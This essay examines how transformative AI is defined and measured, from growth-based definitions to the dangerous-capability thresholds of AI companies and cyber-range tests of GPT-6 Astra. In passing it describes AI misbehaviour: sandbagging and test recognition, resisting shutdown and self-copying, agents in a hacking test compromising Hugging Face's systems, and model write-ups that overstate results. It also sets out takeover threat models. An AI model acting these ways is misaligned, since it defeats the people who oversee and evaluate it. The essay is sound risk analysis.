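Many readers took the term to mean something much smaller. In a later note, Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be partly because people talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a far more modest change. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, which changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

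### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reduce this confusion by separating three levels.

| Level | What AI could change | Historical parallel | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Drone swarms, mass surveillance |
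| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Machines that people direct in everyday language |
| Radically transformative | The basic measures of human progress and well-being | Agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

At every level the change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity qualifies because getting rid of it would disrupt healthcare and trade so badly that huge numbers of people would die. Nuclear weapons qualify because they permanently changed how great powers think about war. A change can be irreversible without being important. The QWERTY keyboard has been the standard for well over a century, and almost nobody expects it to go away, although it is probably not the best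 arrangement of keys. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore also consider how large a change is and how many areas of life it affects.

These levels make it easier to notice when two people mean different things by "transformative." Karnofsky's comparison to the industrial revolution belongs at the radical level, so an economist who calls AI "transformative" and compares it to electricity is making a much weaker claim. But irreversibility is an awkward requirement for anyone concerned with severe harm. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a country's hospitals for a month, thousands of people might die, but the hospitals would reopen and the country might go on much as before. The attack would not count at any level unless it permanently changed something else.

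The levels also do not have to arrive in order. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone caution that radical change could come without smaller changes as warning signs.

### Defining transformative AI by economic growth

The industrial revolution is hard to use as a standard because it changed many things at once. Some researchers have reduced it to one number, the growth rate of gross world product, which is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. By analogy, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster.

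Since 1900 the world economy has grown by about 3% a year, so another tenfold increase would mean about 30%. The time it takes for output to double at a steady growth rate g is

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% this is 0.693 ÷ 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30% it is 0.693 ÷ 0.262, or about 2.6 years. Ten years at 30% would multiply output by almost 14, which takes about 89 years at 3%.

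Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, calls growth of 30% a year "explosive" and illustrates it by speeding up past technological changes tenfold. Britain and the United States took about 70 years, from 1880 to 1950, to bring electricity into their factories and homes, and would instead have taken seven. In about four years, the mobile phone would have gone from a $10,000 device with half an hour of talk time to something that billions of people carry.

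An operational definition based on a growth rate must also specify how to apply it. If a war cut world output from 100 to 70 and output returned to 100 the following year, the economy would have grown by 43% that year just by recovering. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) avoids this problem by requiring world output to exceed 130% of its previous maximum. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu instead required at least ten times the average growth of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. One year of extraordinary growth followed by a slump would satisfy the 130% rule but not Besiroglu's.

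Output figures can also miss changes that matter, because they measure what people buy. If a free chatbot answers questions that lawyers used to charge $300 to answer, measured output may fall even though the clients are better off.

### Prepotent AI

Karnofsky's definition covers good transitions as well as bad ones. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wanted a term for AI that could take control of the future away from humanity. They call an AI system or technology prepotent if its deployment would do both of the following:

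- transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions
- leave no group of people able to stop or reverse that transformation, even if everybody in the group suddenly agreed that they should.

The second requirement is stricter than practical irreversibility. Electricity is practically irreversible because life without it would be terrible, but people could shut down the power stations if everybody agreed to. With prepotent AI, people might be able to influence the direction of the change, but they could not stop it.

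The definition of prepotent AI doesn't require that it kill anyone. Critch and Krueger use a separate term, unsurvivable AI, for systems whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species can't survive. They think prepotent AI could easily turn out to be unsurvivable too. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. An unstoppable change to the planet might leave all of these conditions intact, but humans depend on many such conditions, and a change could disrupt them in many ways.

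*ARCHES* lists three abilities that might make AI prepotent. It might do science and engineering better than all the world's experts together. It might copy itself and use up resources faster than people could react. Or it might persuade nations to hand over control of their resources. None of these requires AI to be good at everything. A virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself by multiplying faster than the immune system can respond. In a short description of the paper, Critch therefore calls prepotence a weaker property than human-level AI or superintelligence, but still enough to threaten humanity's existence.

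Critch and Krueger's definition describes what people should fear more clearly than most definitions of AGI do. It has a drawback as a test, because anyone who waits to see whether a system is unstoppable will find out too late to stop it. Evaluators would have to look for the abilities on Critch and Krueger's list before deployment, which means using capability-based definitions to detect a danger defined by its effects.

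### Why effects make a poor alarm

Prepotent AI is an extreme case, but other impact-based definitions have a similar problem with timing. A company may finish a capable model, then spend a year connecting it to its own systems and another persuading staff to use it, before the model's effects appear in statistics.

Laws can also hold back AI's effects, as Morris and colleagues pointed out when discussing definitions based on economic value. Partly for this reason, Davidson's later *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a rapid rise in AI's capabilities from a rapid rise in its impact.

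Even when something changes, people may disagree about whether AI caused it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes research on how chatbots have affected young workers. One American study found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but it was not strongly linked to which firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused at least part of it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that historians still don't agree on how much of the industrial revolution was due to the steam engine.

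*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) raises the most serious objection to using GDP for anyone concerned with catastrophe. It argues that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this could easily come before economic growth speeds up. To accelerate the whole world economy, AI probably has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products and build factories. A political takeover might need only one very clever system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. A government might also keep its best AI secret, in which case growth would not rise.

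Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent for power shifting long before economic growth accelerates. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, so anyone there who relied on the growth rate to detect a revolutionary change would have been more than three centuries late.

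Kokotajlo claims only that the two events are too loosely connected for growth to serve as a guide, not that AI will follow this pattern. The precedent is also stronger evidence against growth statistics than against impact-based definitions in general. Anyone watching the balance of power instead of the economy would easily have noticed the arrival of Cortés, but only when it was already affecting them.

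### Potential impact

Defenders of impact-based definitions can reply that effects are what people care about. People worry about a model's ability to break into computer networks because break-ins do harm. A definition based on capability alone may also direct attention to impressive abilities that turn out to matter little. Kokotajlo rejects growth as a measure but still wants to start from the effects that matter. He would rather work hard to make such a definition precise than choose a precise one that doesn't capture what matters.

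AI can be defined by its potential for impact, which avoids having to wait for the effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include the word "potential" in all three of their levels because nobody can say for certain what a system will cause. Cotra's definition also requires only that the software would speed up growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. Summaries tend to leave out this assumption about use, which means that a ban would not disqualify the software. Davidson later measured progress towards AGI in a similar way. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* focuses on the time between AI that "could readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could automate all of them.

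Defining progress by potential impact solves the problem of delay, but somebody has to judge what would happen if people used the system widely. That takes a theory of how abilities turn into effects, and experts may have different theories. Open Philanthropy's note suggests, for example, that the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of its impact had yet to come. This is plausible in hindsight, but an observer in 1810 had no statistic that showed it, and a sceptic could have pointed out that most people still worked on farms.

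### What economists expect from very capable AI

Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities ran a survey to find out how large an effect experts expect from a given level of AI capability. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

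Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human. The descriptions cover what AI can do, not how widely people use it. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

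The participants then forecast the growth of the US economy, both overall and on the assumption that the rapid scenario comes true. These are the median forecasts of annual growth in the five years to each date:

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
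| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

A rise in annual growth from 2.5% to 3.5% would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. In the rapid scenario, the economists also expect the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55%, with AI responsible for roughly half of the decline, or about 10 million jobs. But 3.5% is far below 30%, and the United States last averaged more than 3.5% over a decade in the 1990s.

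AI in the rapid scenario could do most of the world's jobs at the same cost as human workers, so it would probably meet Karnofsky's condition about jobs in 2030. But if the economists are right about what follows, it would not meet the growth-based definition in 2030 or 2050.

A summary by the Forecasting Research Institute gives the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build, and ageing populations and trade wars could cancel out some of the gains. Several economists doubted that any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Some of the participants who forecast the fastest growth thought US output might stop being a relevant measure, because it is unclear whether it would include economic activity in space.

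These are opinions about a situation nobody has experienced, and the economists were unsure of them. Their median range for growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario, which they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure, was 1% to 7%. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and used answers from 121. The economists among those 121 were younger and less published than those invited, although adjusting for differences in experience and location changed the results little. The survey closed six months before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the probabilities of the three scenarios may be out of date. This matters less for the growth forecasts in the rapid scenario, because they assume that rapid progress happens.

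Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, not because they expect different capabilities. For example, Besiroglu and Clancy both discussed a world in which AI has automated the vast majority of human tasks, but Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%. A better test of what AI can do would not settle this sort of disagreement.

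### More code, but not much more software

Software development offers some evidence of AI's effects so far. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public data on the developers' activity with records of when they began to use AI tools. They then compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who was similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The data cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone.

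The combined effect of all three shrinks at each step from writing code to publishing software:

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI appears to make developers 17 times as productive when progress is measured by lines of code, but only 30% more productive when it is measured by releases. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months.

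Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, decide what to release and get it to users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. This number describes how easily one input can replace the other, and values below 1 mean that each is of limited use without more of the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong the limit is:

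output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If code and human work both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, while multiplying it by a million raises output by only 26%. Extra code can't raise output beyond that unless people also do more work or AI takes over some of their work.

Demirer and colleagues could judge software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and could not see programs that companies write for internal use. New apps may also need more than three months to find an audience. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment, although developers who adopted coding tools without AI showed no similar jump.

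The same bottlenecks don't necessarily limit harm. A criminal who uses AI to write a program that exploits a security flaw doesn't need code review, a place in an app store or satisfied customers. The attack may fail for other reasons, but a slow rise in software releases is very weak evidence of how soon such an attack could succeed.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect gaps like this to persist. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will mainly determine how fast society changes. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who want to protect existing institutions from disruption.

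Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They ask whether drug testing itself could become faster, for example through computer simulation. Many people don't consider this question because they think either that a superintelligence will cure everything anyway or that the trials prove little will change. On this view, the delay between capability and effect is partly a policy choice.

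Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use electricity as their standard for "transformative", so people who call AI normal and people who call it transformative disagree partly about words. They also disagree about substance. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes different in kind from those of earlier inventions.

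Recent sales suggest that adoption can be fast. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum post, reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 200% to 300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800%, and that Anthropic then tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026. Companies of that size almost never grow so quickly. But revenue only measures what customers pay for AI, and Demirer and colleagues' study of developers shows that use of a tool can rise a lot before the final product changes much.

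### Could automated research shorten the delay?

The main argument for a much shorter delay is that AI could do the research and development that improves AI and the rest of the economy. Davidson bases this argument on a theory of economic history. For thousands of years, new ideas such as better farming methods allowed the population to grow, and a larger population had more ideas. This feedback loop sped up growth. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they became wealthier, which broke the loop, and growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady since 1900. If AI systems could come up with ideas as well as people do, the loop would start again, because better ideas would produce better chips and software, which would allow more AI systems to run.

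Davidson also compares AI with other machines. The first billion laptops make many workers more productive, but the eleventh billion are almost useless because there is nobody left to use them. AI that can do anything a person can do with a laptop would remove that limit.

Davidson says the argument holds only if AI replaces people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories, and that even a few essential tasks that still needed humans could hold back everything else. According to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, the researcher Ege Erdil doubts that automating all remote work would produce explosive growth by itself, because most jobs also require physical action. Kapoor and colleagues add that AI has improved much faster on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones such as research. When they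 tested leading AI agents on writing papers, expert reviewers rejected the results.

The two positions may be less opposed than they look, because institutions slow some kinds of change more than others. A hospital needs regulators, doctors and patients to accept a new drug, while an AI company needs hardly anyone's permission to have its models run experiments on the next model. AI research could therefore speed up for years while medicine and law changed slowly, widening the gap between what AI can do and what it has done to the economy.

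In one version of this, which Kokotajlo compares to a sonic boom, the effects of several generations of AI arrive almost together. Suppose a model that could double economic growth takes three years to spread through the economy, while automated research produces a much better model every six months. By the time the growth rate doubled, developers would be six generations further on, and one of the newer models might already be able to cause a catastrophe. A government that waited for the growth figures before requiring safeguards would be writing rules for a three-year-old model.

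## Which capabilities matter for severe risk, and how are they measured?

A government that wants safeguards in place before the growth figures change has to look at what AI systems can do. An overall ability score won't help much, because two systems with the same average can pose very different dangers. Many people who work on AI risk therefore track a short list of specific abilities.

They argue that an AI system can only cause severe harm by doing something, whether a person tells it to or it acts on its own. What it can do depends on its abilities and on what people let it use, such as the internet, a bank account or laboratory equipment. Likeness to humans is neither necessary for harm, as the flaw-finding system that can't chat shows, nor sufficient, as ELIZA shows. So risk assessors should ask which abilities a particular harm requires and whether a system has them.

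Likeness to humans can still matter under this argument. Impersonation helps a fraudster, for example, so it can go on the list of abilities. The argument also doesn't require AI to be general. METR says its scenarios for severe harm from AGI, which include biological weapons and loss of human control, could arise to a lesser degree from systems that fall short of AGI. The argument shows that harm requires certain abilities, but it doesn't show that a system with them will do harm.

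### From a threat model to a list of abilities

Analysts work out which abilities matter by writing a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, who would cause it and what they would need. Suppose the harm is a biological attack by a few people with undergraduate training in science. They would have to choose what to make, obtain materials, get the laboratory work right and avoid the police. At each step, the analyst asks whether such a group could manage with textbooks and a search engine. AI adds little at the steps where it could. If groups like this usually fail at a step, perhaps because the work takes skills that people learn by being shown, the analyst adds the missing skill to the list of abilities that matter, and evaluators test whether AI can supply it.

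A high score on a biology quiz may be a poor measure of risk. If a group is held back by something other than knowledge, a model that knows more biology doesn't bring it much closer to an attack.

In the influential paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues list nine capabilities that matter for extreme risk: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, a model's awareness of its own situation, and self-proliferation (copying itself and keeping the copies running). Some of these, such as acquiring weapons, lead almost directly to harm, while others, such as long-horizon planning, are useful for almost anything and become worrying when combined with other capabilities. They propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough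 to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims itself.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is about a different threat, AI taking power from humanity. Carlsmith names three properties that make this a concern. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out. It also understands the world well enough to see what it would gain by having power over people. A system could have all three properties and still be very bad at many things people do easily.

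Companies have turned such lists into policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An ability gets the closest attention if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the ability to a severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
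- The harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition.
- Nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
- People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to prevent it once it had begun.

Three areas met these criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put other capabilities on a second list for further research. These include a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to "sandbag", which means to perform differently in a test than in real use.

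The second criterion is understandable, because a company can't apply a threshold it can't measure. But a harm can be severe even if nobody knows how to test for it. The main list includes only dangers that are both serious and measurable, and anyone who reads only that list could easily mistake it for a list of all the serious ones.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic word their thresholds

OpenAI has two levels for each area: "High", which requires safeguards before a model's release, and "Critical", which also requires them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for some of the same areas. The table shortens both companies' wording.

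| Area | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish with suitable equipment and no human help | Significantly helps people with basic training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe; a second threshold covers help for stronger teams with weapons far worse than COVID-19 |
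| Cyberattack | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Fits two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year |

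Anthropic's column gives the February 2026 wording. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to better match the threat it had in mind, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also has a threshold for sabotage, which covers AI that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that it could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Unlike the other thresholds, which concern only what a system can do, this one depends partly on how people use it.

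The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers the three areas in the table, plus harmful manipulation. A model reaches the framework's strictest threshold for AI research if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

The companies agree most closely about weapons. Both OpenAI and Anthropic worry first about people with a little scientific training, because they far outnumber experts. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is important because if evaluators compared each model only with the one before it, every step might look small, and a series of models could go from useless to very dangerous without any of them crossing a threshold.

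They differ most on cyberattacks. Anthropic revised its policy three times between February and May 2026 without adding a cyber threshold. Yet in November, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, it postponed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. A company can therefore take a danger seriously without setting a formal threshold for it, but outsiders then have no stated level to compare the model with, so they can't tell whether the company acted early or late.

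None of these thresholds is yet an operational definition, because they don't specify how many systems count as "many" or how much help is "significant". Anthropic says it can't specify in detail ahead of time which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and admits that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good one.

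### The "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company goes from a threat model to a rating. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattack is that a model able to find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software could let a single actor cause a catastrophe, for example by attacking military or industrial systems. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. A criminal or hostile government might use the model, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody authorised. The second could happen inside the company before release, so OpenAI wants safeguards for such models during development.

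On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model where that work didn't yet meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. This was weak evidence because the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then used Astra to look for flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

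An outside evaluator found a large improvement too, but also a limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from tests on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These results are compatible with OpenAI's verdict, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, not all. But someone who took "hardened" to mean "at Irregular's Elite level" would have reached the opposite verdict from the same scores.

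In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a test closer to the other half of the threshold, which concerns whole attacks. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. AISI's earlier ranges contained planted weaknesses. The new one, called Zero Energy, has none and is better protected. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months on the range with a security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

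The network belonged to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Evaluators gave each model only the goal of taking control of the research systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

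This result gives some support to each part of OpenAI's wording. The models had only a high-level goal. They designed experiments, built their own tools and found routes that AISI had not built into the test network, so their strategies were new in at least some sense. AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both models. The test provides much less evidence about whether they could find flaws in many critical systems, since it used only one network.

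Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate above about 74% on this network. But because every run used the same network, the result doesn't show how the models would do on others, and more runs on this one wouldn't either.

### What the test left out

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the differences AISI acknowledged between Zero Energy and a real company.

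The network had software that blocks some attacks automatically, but no security team, human or AI, was there to investigate alarms. This matters a great deal because a typical run takes 15 hours, and a defender who noticed something in the third hour could disconnect the machines. One of the standard Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

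A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could skip the opening stage of the attack, breaking into the computers on the network's edge, and still reach protected parts of the network. This is probably the most important gap for a threshold that requires a complete attack.

The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations depend heavily on cloud services. It also had no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that large organisations accumulate. It's hard to say whether these differences made the task easier or harder for the models. Cloud services might have stopped them, but careless users and forgotten equipment might have helped them.

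Other omissions make the result an underestimate. AISI thinks the models could do better with better supporting software, a larger budget, or a person to steer them, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

OpenAI's safeguards were also off. That was right for a test of ability, because someone who stole the model or got round the safeguards could use it without them. But it means the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with Astra.

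The evidence makes OpenAI's rating reasonable. A model that does original security research for $168 and takes over a carefully protected network has an ability that people should guard closely, even if a good security team might have caught it this time. Showing that it could take over any company's network would require tests on more than one network, with defenders present.

### One capability, several answers

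Automated AI research is harder to define than hacking. In the threat model, AI speeds up the work that improves AI, so new dangers appear faster than people can find and control them. The companies have chosen different signs of this. OpenAI's High level describes help for individual researchers. Its Critical level can be met by either a superhuman research agent, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, or a fivefold speed-up that has already lasted for months, which it calls a lagging indicator. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress.

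Anthropic's phrase about two years of progress in one could be read to mean that researchers become twice as productive, or that AI's capabilities improve twice as fast. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the second. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. If every researcher designs twice as many experiments but the company has no more computers to run them on, progress may hardly speed up.

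A simple calculation shows how far help with individual tasks is from a faster pace. Suppose AI takes over a share p of researchers' work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

AI has to take over half the work to double the pace, and 80% to reach OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. A real laboratory would need to automate more than that, because somebody has to check the AI's work and experiments take time to run. But AI might also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

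Four sources from October and November 2026 measure different aspects of how far AI can automate AI research. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counted how often its agents finished tasks that its researchers handed to them. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested judgement about experiments by having the AI or a human expert choose the experiments and draw the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. Google DeepMind examined its own pace of progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

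| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can agents finish tasks that take a researcher two to four hours? (OpenAI) | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Can AI choose experiments well? (*TasteVal*) | Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts' attempts on each of eight tasks |
| Can AI invent a training method as good as a recent human one? (Epoch AI) | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% |
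| Is AI progress speeding up as a result? (Google DeepMind) | No significant speed-up |

The results in the second and third rows are consistent, even though AI appears better than people at research in the second and hardly able to do it in the third. The tests used different models, and choosing the next experiment in a well-defined problem is a different skill from coming up with a new method.

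Each measure also has its own weakness. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, so the success rate could rise because the agents improve or because the researchers learn which tasks suit them. The rate also varies within the company, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Epoch AI's test is hard to repeat because models learn about published methods. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is a reason to be careful with any measure that relies on an AI's account of its work.

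Google DeepMind's measure is the only one of the four that directly addresses Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's lagging indicator. By October, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The steady rate and Kavukcuoglu's claim could both be true if the company now needs that help to keep up its old pace, but neither includes an estimate of the pace without AI.

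Anthropic reached different conclusions depending on what it measured. On 9 November, it wrote in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet its threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing with financial regulators that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be right, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A forecast gives the company more time to prepare than a measurement does, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

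### What if the list leaves something out?

A threat model covers only the dangers somebody thought of. Even if evaluators test for hacking, weapons and automated research, a model could pass every test and then do harm in a way nobody considered.

The differences between the lists suggest that choosing what to include is more a matter of judgement than necessity. Persuasion was on Shevlane and colleagues' list in 2023, and manipulation is in Google DeepMind's framework, but OpenAI's 2025 framework has persuasion on neither of its lists. An ability can also cause harm in an unexpected setting. In 2026, agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Every list included hacking, but this harm came from the test itself, with no criminal involved.

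Defenders of these lists can reply that companies revise them, and that many unforeseen harms would still depend on a few general abilities, such as planning over long periods or acting without supervision. Evaluators who track those abilities have some chance of noticing a danger before they know what specific harm it could cause. A sudden jump in scores on broad tests can also be a reason to look again, even though an overall score doesn't identify the danger.

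This reply is valid but limited, because a general ability such as long-range planning makes a poor threshold when customers pay for it and every new model has more of it. The alternatives don't handle surprises better, though. A test of likeness to humans would also have missed the Hugging Face incident, and a measure of impact would have recorded it only afterwards. Nobody should therefore treat a clean result on the list as proof that a model is safe.

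### What if the test understates the model?

A model's score depends on elicitation, which is the work evaluators do to get its best performance, using prompts, tools or further training. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 98.6% at the same reasoning effort, show how much elicitation can matter. If evaluators do too little of it, they can place a dangerous model below the threshold.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have caused a serious underestimate of its models' capabilities. Tests can also underestimate what attackers could do with a model, because attackers have longer to experiment than evaluators and can use tools that didn't exist at the time of the test.

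More troublingly, a model may perform badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging, or behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes and may notice tests more often than it thinks. OpenAI's policy is to work around sandbagging or assume the highest performance the model could plausibly reach.

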